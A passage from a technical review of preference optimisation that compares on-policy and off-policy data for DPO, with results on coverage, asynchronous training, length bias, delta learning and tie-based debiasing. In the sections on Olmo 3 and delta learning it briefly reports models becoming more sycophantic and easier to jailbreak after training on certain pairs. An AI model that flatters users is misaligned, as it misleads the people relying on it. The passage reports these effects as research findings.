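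When the reference is reset to the current policy at every step, every reward margin is zero at the start of the step. The σ(−margin) factor in the gradient therefore stays at 0.5, and the loss never pulls the policy back towards the SFT model. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so some of this extra gain may come from fitting that model's preferences more closely.

### Why each round makes the next more informative

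In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues explain why a few rounds can be enough. For a log-linear policy, let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance between the policy's weights after $k$ rounds and the best weights. Let $C(r)$ be the worst-case coverage factor at distance $r$. It compares how much the features vary among the best policy's responses with how much they vary among the responses of a policy up to $r$ away. A large factor means that the current policy's samples rarely show the differences that matter. With $n$ new pairs in each round, the bound shrinks according to

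$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\, C(r_k)$$

where $A$ depends on the number of features, β and the range of the weights, plus logarithmic terms. In the worst case $C(r)$ can be as large as $e^{2r}$, so getting closer to the best policy makes the next batch much more informative. Suppose that this worst case holds, the starting distance is 3 and $A/n$ is 0.005:

| Rounds completed | Bound on distance from the best weights | Coverage factor for the next round |
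|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.2 |

If all five batches came from the starting policy instead, the coverage factor would stay at 403 and the bound would be 0.64, ignoring the logarithmic terms. Almost all of the improvement comes in the first three rounds, after which the number of pairs per round limits further progress. The batches also have to be large enough. With a fifth as many pairs per round, the first bound would be 3.18, larger than the starting distance, and the guarantee would fail.

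Kim and colleagues prove that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ samples offline, where $R$ is the starting distance. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$. Poor coverage by the starting policy therefore multiplies the total number of samples needed offline, but only adds samples at the start when the data is refreshed. They also design a fixed sampling distribution that spreads evenly over the features. Two rounds are enough if half of the samples come from this distribution and half from the current policy.

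The theorem assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the policy can express the best solution, and that every feature varies under the best policy. It also assumes that coverage changes smoothly with distance and that each round finds the minimum of the loss. Its features stay fixed during training, whereas a language model's change. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why refreshing helps than for predicting how many rounds a particular model needs.

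Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for chat on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model as judge. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Off-policy DPO reached 41.3% after three passes through a fixed dataset, about 70% of the on-policy gain. Fresh data therefore had a much smaller advantage than in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat results.

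There is also a theoretical reason not to move the reference. If each round uses the previous policy as the reference and solves its objective exactly, the reward's effect compounds. After $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(K r/\beta)$, which is the solution for a β that is $K$ times smaller. With enough rounds, the policy would give only the highest-scoring response. REBEL, a related method that moves its reference in this way, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell slightly to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version corrected for the compounding kept improving, to 44.1%.

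### How much delay training tolerates

Refreshing the data at every step also wastes hardware, since the chips used for training sit idle during generation, and vice versa. Asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time, so the policy always learns from slightly old responses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers build such systems assuming that nearly on-policy data is good enough.

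Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured the effect of delay on TL;DR. They had the policy generate $N$ batches at a time, then trained on them one after another, for 256 steps in total. At $N = 64$, the policy generated new responses only four times. PPO's win rate fell as $N$ grew, though $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. Online DPO was the most robust to delay and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$.

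Imitating the better of two responses lost much more than DPO did. This looks like the reverse of Tang and colleagues' shuffling result, where order mattered for IPO and hardly at all for imitation, but the two tests make data stale in different ways. A shuffled dataset includes good responses from late in training, which a policy can usefully imitate at any time, whereas a delayed policy can imitate only its own earlier responses, which are no better than what it already writes.

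Larger policies were more robust to off-policy data. Runs with a 410-million-parameter policy fell far short of the best result at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at $N = 64$. A larger reward model did not increase robustness.

A one-step delay between generating data and training on it caused no measurable loss in performance. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot with and without the delay. Each version beat human-written responses 57.2% of the time, but the delayed (asynchronous) run took 38% less time. On school maths problems, a smaller model scored 52.6% with the delay and 52.2% without it.

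The tolerable delay also depends on how fast the policy changes. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the refresh interval and the learning rate for two small Llama models on maths. Runs were stable when the product of the two was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, so doubling the interval meant roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable. Some runs improved for a while before collapsing, so a short trial can make a bad setting look safe.

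DPO may tolerate older data than GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO chat run trained well with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and an interval of 10 steps, although the product of the two was about three times the lowest value at which GRPO collapsed. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and batch sizes differ. A plausible reason for a difference is that GRPO weights old responses by how much their probability has changed since the policy generated them, while the DPO loss contains no such weights. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that after long delays a few responses get enormous weights and dominate the update. Their correction, which lowers the learning rate when this happens, kept training stable with responses 128 steps old.

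### The judge can be stale too

Refreshing the data replaces the responses but usually keeps the same judge. If that judge is a reward model trained on old pairs, it may score the new responses incorrectly. One could retrain it alongside the policy, but Guo and colleagues expect this to make training more complicated and expensive.

More rounds do not remove the judge's errors. Kim and colleagues prove a second convergence result for policies that learn directly from a reward model's scores. After $K$ rounds, the error is at most the largest of three terms. The first shrinks as the number of samples grows, and the second shrinks exponentially with $K$. The third is the reward model's own error on the best policy's responses, which doesn't shrink. If the reward model was trained on old pairs, those responses are the least likely to be in its training data. On-policy DPO has the same limit,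 because it converges to the preferences of its judge.

Fresh responses also don't make up for prompts missing from training. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score of Lanchantin and colleagues' model from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though every training response was new. Training on chat and maths prompts together gave 57.3%, close to the result of training on maths alone.

### Length as a test case

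Suppose that when two answers are equally good and one is 50 tokens longer, a judge picks the longer one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward difference of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

Suppose that answer lengths under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, regardless of quality. The ideal policy's average is 300 tokens. If the reference is fixed, the average stays there in further rounds, since fresh labels still reflect the judge's 55% preference. If the reference moves each round, the average grows by 100 tokens per round, to 400 after two rounds and 500 after three. So a weak preference can make answers steadily longer even when the data is refreshed.

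Real policies do produce longer responses under online training. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot experiment, responses averaged 198 tokens before DPO, 286 after synchronous training and 291 after asynchronous training, so the extra step of staleness made almost no difference to length. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw responses lengthen in their online and semi-online chat runs, which they attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. To limit the effect, they selected checkpoints using a reward that corrects for length.

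Guo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the judge controls length. When they instructed the judge to prefer very short answers, responses fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Offline, changing the preference like this would mean relabelling the dataset. But the shortest answers scored 3.26 out of 5, barely above the SFT model's 3.19, so the instruction had removed some useful length along with the padding.

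An unbiased judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths task, the program that checked answers ignored length, but at the start of training the model's shorter responses were more often correct, so length predicted the label. When the reference model stayed fixed, responses sometimes collapsed to very short ones and accuracy on validation problems fell. When it moved with the policy, training stayed stable and responses gradually got longer. A moving reference helped here, despite the theoretical warning about compounding.

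### Which spurious features fresh responses can remove

On-policy sampling removes features that predict the label only because different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. It can also correct a habit that was once linked to quality, if the judge neither favours nor penalises the habit and the policy still produces answers with and without it.

That variety can disappear. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, which measures how varied its choices are. On maths, entropy fell sharply in every online and semi-online run, and they had limited success stabilising it with an added penalty. As a policy's responses become more alike, fresh pairs contain fewer comparisons that could correct undesirable behaviour.

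Features that the judge rewards can get stronger each time the data is refreshed, as bold text and lists did in Zhang and colleagues' online run. In a "self-rewarding" set-up, the policy judges its own responses, so no outside judge can interrupt this growth. Developers can stop it by changing the judge, but not by collecting new responses more often.

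## When does off-policy data do as well as on-policy data, or better?

If the policy is weak, both responses in an on-policy pair may be poor, and the judge can only pick the less bad one. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO on the models' own responses, and three got worse in the first round.

### Two rounds of training in every order

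Sun and colleagues trained each model with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either existing UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written, or pairs that the model had just sampled for the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds, so a better judge can't explain the differences. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent. "Off" means UltraFeedback pairs and "on" means the model's own.

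| Model | Start | Off | On | Off, then off | Off, then on | On, then off | On, then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

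Llama, which had already been through RLHF, did better with fresh pairs in both rounds. Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning and did better when it started with the old pairs. Starting with its own responses left its win rate 7 points lower after one round. After a second round on fresh pairs it reached 19.2%, compared with 33.3% for the run that began with UltraFeedback. Qwen did best with no fresh pairs. Most of the differences for Phi-2 and Pythia are too small to interpret, because at a win rate of 5% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts the standard error is about 0.8 points.

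Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the policy rarely writes anything the judge rates highly, so it gains most from diverse pairs. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it already writes good responses fairly often and gains most from high-quality pairs.

They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr and better than UltraFeedback's, but the two responses in each pair were more alike. Starting from the SFT model, Zephyr gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback, 5.4 from the Llama pairs and 5.6 from its own pairs, so it made almost no difference whether Llama or Zephyr had written the pairs. After a round on UltraFeedback, the gains were 3.0, 8.6 and 12.5 points, so UltraFeedback now helped least and Zephyr's own pairs helped most.

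This is weaker evidence that diversity explains the early gains than that there are two stages. Sun and colleagues measured diversity by the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities during training, but DPO itself widens that gap. UltraFeedback also often pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's, and a larger difference in quality within each pair could explain the early gains equally well.

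### Finding the boundary

Sun and colleagues decide which data to use next by comparing two of the policy's responses with the dataset's two responses on each of 2,000 prompts. PairRM judges each policy response against each dataset response, which gives four comparisons per prompt. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the next round uses the policy's responses. Otherwise it uses the dataset's. The check takes about 3% of the compute of one pass of DPO training.

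The rule is based on a harder question, which is whether the policy or the dataset's source ranks responses more like the judge does. If each source gives its own responses the higher probability, the answer depends only on whose responses the judge prefers. The policies gave their own responses the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons, so in practice the rule measures quality, not diversity.

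The rule identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases (five models, each from three starting points), though several differences are within the noise. It failed for Zephyr after a round on its own responses. PairRM ranked Zephyr's responses higher 58% of the time, but UltraFeedback produced the larger gain, 8.5 points against 5.5. GPT-4 ranked Zephyr's responses above UltraFeedback's chosen ones only 46% of the time, so the boundary might have been elsewhere with a different judge. The rule also failed in a test with the SLiC-HF loss, where following it meant training Llama on fresh pairs after a round on UltraFeedback. Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

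These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh samples most useful when the policy rarely wrote the best responses. But their policies could improve gradually, because a policy learning to write shorter responses always produces some samples shorter than the rest. Phi-2's samples may contain nothing that resembles a much better answer.

### Why the chosen response matters most

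Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a preference dataset mainly needs good chosen responses, whoever wrote them. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, raising the chosen response from second-worst to best increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected response only moved the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%.

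Improving the chosen responses also widens the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues varied the two separately. Improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same. On school maths problems, improving the chosen responses added only 0.7 to 2.8 points.

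They also replaced part of the data with on-policy responses:

| Chosen responses in the off-policy data | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Low quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Adding a little on-policy data helped, but mostly when the off-policy data was already good. It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by about 2 points in the high-quality runs. Pan and colleagues did not test more than 20% on-policy data, citing reports that larger shares can make training unstable, so the experiment doesn't show how well fully on-policy data would have done.

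### Fresh rejected responses add little

A common compromise is to have a stronger model or a person write the chosen response in advance and have the current policy generate the rejected one. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small β, training on these pairs is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

Recall that the DPO gradient on a pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)(g_w - g_l)$, where $m$ is the reward margin and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. For small margins, σ(−m) is close to ½ − m/4. Keeping only the ½ leaves $-\frac{\beta}{2}(g_w - g_l)$. But if the current policy generates the rejected responses, the average of $g_l$ is zero:

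$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The rejected responses therefore cancel out on average, and what remains is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones. The m/4 term mainly adds a pull towards the reference policy. If $\pi^*$ now denotes the source of the chosen responses, the whole gradient is approximately

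$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

The approximation gets worse as margins grow, and the cancellation requires the developer to keep sampling new rejected responses. The two methods performed similarly in the experiments. On UltraFeedback prompts, supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval and DPO with fresh rejected responses scored 37.6%. Their scores on each of the other four benchmarks differed by less than a point.

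Ordinary offline DPO did slightly better than either. It used the same best responses as the chosen ones and a fixed worst response as the rejected one, and it beat the version with fresh rejected responses on eight of ten scores across two datasets. On UltraFeedback, for example, it scored 64.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the version with fresh rejected responses scored 62.0%. Many of the other differences are small, but they give no reason to refresh only the rejected responses.

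### Learning from two weaker models

Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal DPO policy allows the policy to become better than the chosen responses, although they also suggest that the quality of those responses limits how good it can become. In this formula, which also accounts for the sycophancy results, DPO multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a ratio raised to the power 1/β. The ratio is the probability that the writer of the chosen responses would produce that response, divided by the probability that the writer of the rejected responses would.

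Suppose the policy answers 50% of questions correctly and two weaker models answer 40% and 30% correctly. Imitating the 40% model would lower the policy's accuracy to 40%. Now suppose DPO trains the policy to prefer the 40% model's answers to the 30% model's, and the two models differ only in how often they are right. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the policy's odds of a correct answer by (0.4/0.3)/(0.6/0.7), or 1.56, which raises its accuracy to 61%. A lower β would raise it further. The formula assumes that the policy can separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which no real policy does perfectly.

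Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this idea. According to the hypothesis, a pair can improve a policy even if the chosen response is no better than what the policy already writes, provided the rejected one is worse. They also trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, labelling the larger model's response as chosen without any judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks:

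| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | Various stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets performed as well as one whose GPT-4o labels cost roughly $10,000. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels based on model size, and using GPT-4o's labels instead made little difference to the average score.

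Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, and not every pair worked. Gains grew with the difference in quality, up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training. They suspect that DPO suppressed good behaviour because the rejected responses were much better than the policy's own.

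They also found that improving the chosen responses stopped helping once they were about as good as the policy's. Pan and colleagues started from the same model and found large benefits from improving the chosen responses. The findings would be compatible if Pan and colleagues' lower tiers were worse than the policy's own responses, but nobody has tested the two explanations together.

### How Olmo 3 used the idea

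*Olmo 3* describes the same approach at a larger scale. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, the Allen Institute for AI took chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, for 200,000 prompts. The developers did this partly because their usual method has a judge compare responses from many models, and few open models reveal their reasoning. Their other reason was that further supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3-32B responses lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

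DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. In single runs, the average score over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 71.9 when reinforcement learning followed directly, and 74.1 when DPO came between the two. The developers still had to choose how much data to use, because they found that stopping early was important for good results.

### The same mechanism amplifies habits

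The amplification behind these gains affects habits as well as skills. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, a small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. After DPO training on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote an average of 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the labels, the average was 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it was 6.1.

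Geng and colleagues' theory shows when such habits can outweigh the useful signal. They model the policy and the two writers as linear classifiers and measure each one's quality by its cosine similarity to the correct classifier. These are $\alpha_0$ for the policy, $\alpha_c$ for the better writer and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training improves the policy if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

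where $s$ measures how far the difference between the writers points in the same direction as the policy's existing errors. If the writers' errors are random and there are many dimensions, $s$ is usually close to zero. For a policy that is 80% accurate and writers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of writer pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

Real models make systematic errors. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B version. Training on pairs that favoured the 3B model's responses reduced Tülu's average score on three tests of jailbreak resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data reduced it only to 79.1. The dataset that gave the best benchmark average therefore also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. The sycophancy that Olmo 3 learned from its Qwen pairs fits the same pattern.

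Data from a single pair of writers did not always improve benchmark scores either. Curci and colleagues found almost no benefit for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whereas Geng and colleagues raised the 7-billion version's score from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as its original dataset did. Model size or response length might explain the difference. Geng and colleagues' best pair had slightly shorter chosen responses on average, while most of Curci and colleagues' pairs had longer ones. Geng and colleagues had also selected their pair because it did best on Tülu.

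For the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, the Olmo 3 developers could also draw on a larger pool of models. They added judged responses from this pool to the data written by a single pair of models, and they report that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

### Offline DPO in current training pipelines

In these pipelines, offline DPO takes little compute and sits between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which often uses automatic checks of maths, code or instruction-following. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses this order for OLMo 2 1B, with two stages of reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows Olmo 3's recipe with 150,000 preference pairs but leaves out the reinforcement learning. These recipes all come from the Allen Institute, so they don't show how common the order is at other developers.

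Off-policy data is appealing largely because generating text takes a lot of computing. When the institute trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning, 20 machines generated responses while 8 did the training, and those 8 spent 75% of their time waiting. With offline DPO, the developer generates each response once and can reuse it in every later run.

Fresh data costs even more for agents that search the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter research agent. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained their final agent with supervised fine-tuning, followed by offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs. DPO raised all six benchmark scores, by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

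Their pairs were on-policy at the start, though. The agent's own SFT version had generated them and a language model had scored them, so they became off-policy only as training gradually changed the agent. The saving is also smaller than the reported zero search cost for training suggests, because collecting the data required live searches. The supervised stage used 33,000 search records, and their tasks took about 11 tool calls each. At $1 per 1,000 searches, that could add up to about $370, though other developers can now reuse the data for free.

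OffSeeker does not show that offline training is enough to match the best results. WebExplorer-8B, an agent trained with reinforcement learning, beat it on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. Reinforcement learning added 7 to 16 points to the scores of WebSailor-v2, a larger agent, but very little to DeepDive-9B's scores on two of its three benchmarks. A fair test would start from one checkpoint and train it both offline and with reinforcement learning.

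### When old data is safe to use

The best-supported condition for off-policy data to match or beat on-policy data is that a trusted judge prefers the dataset's responses to the policy's own. The evidence covers five models but only one dataset and one judge. A developer can easily check the condition before training. On-policy data also adds little when the starting policy already writes the best responses often, as Tajwar and colleagues showed in controlled tasks. It may therefore help most between these extremes, when the policy is good enough to produce responses worth learning from but still has much to improve. No experiment has followed one model through the whole range.

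Preference pairs written by two other models can be useful if the model that wrote the chosen responses is better in the ways that matter and no worse in other ways. The experiments with reversed labels show that the direction of the difference between the two models matters. A developer can estimate that direction before training by testing both models for habits such as sycophancy, but only for the habits they think to test.

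A later stage is less certain to repair the damage. DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model's score on an instruction-following test from 77.9 to 75.9. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 88.2, but that stage directly rewarded following instructions. No such reward targeted sycophancy, which increased further on one test during reinforcement learning.

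## What can be done when the dataset cannot be refreshed?

A developer who cannot collect more judgements can still change the pairs or the loss. The right change depends on the problem, because correcting for spurious features does not improve poor coverage, and limiting the reward margin does not address spurious features.

### Adding ties to weaken a spurious feature

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has bullet points and the other doesn't. Moya and colleagues propose adding such pairs, which they call ties, to the training data and letting a coin flip decide which response counts as chosen. The DPO loss stays the same. If the policy gives a tie a reward margin of $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

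$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big] \approx \log 2 + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

This is lowest at $m = 0$, so training on a tie moves the policy towards giving both responses the same implicit reward. The responses differ only in the spurious feature, so in a log-linear policy the tie changes only that feature's weight. A fresh pair from a judge who ignores bullet points would have the same effect, so ties can partly replace new judgements.

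In the earlier notation, ties add nothing to μ, the average feature difference, because the random labels cancel. They do add to the spurious part of Σ. Moya and colleagues call this added curvature, meaning that the loss now rises more steeply as the spurious weight moves away from zero. Let $t$ be the share of ties in the training set, and let $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_{\text{tie}}$ be the mean squared spurious differences in the ordinary pairs and in the ties. If all the spurious features vary equally and independently of one another, then for small margins

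$$\frac{\|\tilde\theta_s^{\text{mix}}\|}{\|\tilde\theta_s\|} \le \frac{(1-t)\,\lambda_0}{(1-t)\,\lambda_0 + t\,\lambda_{\text{tie}}}$$

When ties make up 30% of the pairs and vary the spurious features five times as much as the ordinary pairs do, the spurious weight falls to at most 32% of its former size. In the earlier example, where quality and a spurious feature each had a weight of 0.267, the spurious weight falls to 0.069 and the weight on quality rises to 0.365. The average margin rises from 0 to 0.059 on pairs where the spurious feature favours the worse response. It falls from 0.107 to 0.087 on pairs like those in training, because the policy relies less on a feature that did predict the label there.

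Moya and colleagues tested this on their synthetic hotel task, which includes spurious attributes such as lobby size. Ties between hotels of nearly equal quality made up 30% of the training set. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best spurious attributes and the other had the worst. In "uninformative" ties, the spurious attributes still tracked the small remaining difference in quality.

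| Relation between spurious attributes and quality | Ordinary DPO | Uninformative ties | Informative ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.25% | 91.20% | 92.40% |
| Removed | 74.00% | 81.85% | 82.85% |
| Reversed | 64.20% | 76.90% | 86.70% |

The informative ties did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test pairs, and they recovered most of the accuracy lost when the correlation was reversed. Accuracy was higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed. This is odd, because a model that ignored the attributes should do about equally well on all three tests.

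Adding even a small number of ties can improve accuracy considerably. In a repeat experiment with five runs per setting, accuracy on the reversed pairs rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the pairs (about 560 ties added to 5,000 ordinary pairs). With as many ties as ordinary pairs, it reached 86.4%.

Making the ties is the hard part. If the developer knows the spurious feature, they can edit a response to change that feature without changing the content. If not, Moya and colleagues suggest making such edits for a list of suspected features, such as length and formatting, or pairing responses written for other prompts. But *Selective Tie Learning* points out that the guarantee doesn't cover these pairs, because responses to different prompts also differ in content.

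### Choosing which ties to add

If the policy already gives both responses in a tie the same implicit reward, training on that tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore scores each tie before training. It measures reliance on spurious features by their "energy" $E$, the mean squared contribution that they make to the reward margin before scaling by β. For a log-linear policy, adding tie $j$ with a small weight reduces this energy in proportion to

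$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $m_j$ is the policy's margin on the tie and $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features. $K_s$ is the curvature of the loss in the spurious weights once the causal weights have readjusted. The tanh factor measures how strongly the tie changes the weights, and the inner product measures whether that change is in a useful direction. If it isn't, the tie can increase the energy. In simulations with a log-linear policy, the formula correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower the energy 99.8% of the time.

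Computing this influence score for a language model requires the gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature. A simpler rule, which needs only forward passes, picks the ties with the largest margins in either direction. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution and vary in the same way as in the ordinary pairs, the expected influence of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2.

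The researchers tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In their version of the hotel task, the spurious attributes did more damage to ordinary DPO:

| Ties added | Accuracy, correlation removed | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 30.5% |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% |

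Selecting ties by influence worked about as well as selecting them by margin on the hotel task, and slightly worse on the task with emojis planted in real safety data. The emoji task was harder to repair. Even with all 2,000 ties, accuracy on reversed pairs reached only 75.5%, and accuracy on pairs like those in training fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. Selection also beat random choice in a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B. On reversed hotel pairs, the model scored 27.2% with 500 random ties, 62.6% with the 500 largest-margin ties and 66.2% with the 500 highest-influence ties.

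To score the ties, the developer must first train a complete DPO policy on the ordinary pairs, and then train a new one with the selected ties. This takes more work than training once on everything, unless a trained policy already exists or the pool is very large.

Continuing to train an existing policy on ties is not a good shortcut either. Continued training from the first policy with all 2,000 ties brought accuracy on reversed hotel pairs to 80.2%, compared with 95.3% when training was restarted. Reliance on the spurious attributes, measured by how much the margin changed when only those attributes changed, rose from 27.4 to 32.8 with continued training but fell to 0.48 with a restart. A continued policy can therefore do better on the test while still using the spurious feature.

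### Subtracting length from the reward

If the developer can measure the spurious feature, the loss can account for it directly. Park and colleagues subtract α for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the derivation of DPO. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual reward margin and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. When the chosen response is longer, the length term explains part of the preference, so the policy needs a smaller margin to reach the same loss.

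The earlier judge's slight preference for length produces a reward difference of 0.2 when one answer is 50 tokens longer. With α = 0.004, the length term accounts for all of this difference, so the policy's margin can be zero. With a larger α, the policy would learn to prefer shorter answers even when the extra length is useful. The same derivation works for any penalty that a program can compute, such as one based on the number of bold headings.

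Park and colleagues tested the length penalty on Pythia 2.8B with Anthropic's data and TL;DR. It kept answers much closer in length to the SFT model's. At the same β, win rates rose slightly on Anthropic's data and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer when policies with equally long answers were compared. Ordinary DPO needed β = 0.5 to match the answer length of a low-β policy trained with the penalty, and the penalised policy's win rate was then almost 20% higher on Anthropic's data and almost 15% higher on TL;DR. These comparisons probably understate the improvement, because GPT-4 was the judge and it tends to favour long answers.

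The penalty also changed how training progressed on Anthropic's data. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, after which its answers grew longer and it moved further from the reference policy. The penalised policy kept improving over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns length and then fails to learn subtler features. But length can't be the whole cause of overfitting, since the penalty did not stop the decline that Rafailov and colleagues measured on TL;DR.

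*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* instead changes how the loss counts the tokens of longer responses, and reports the largest improvements in reasoning. Both methods correct only for length.

### Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to write them

The developer can reduce the weight of pairs whose responses the policy no longer writes. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a hypothetical procedure in which the current policy generates pairs of responses and a program keeps only those with a label in the old dataset. Each old pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Multiplying the pair's loss by this product gives the same average without generating any text.

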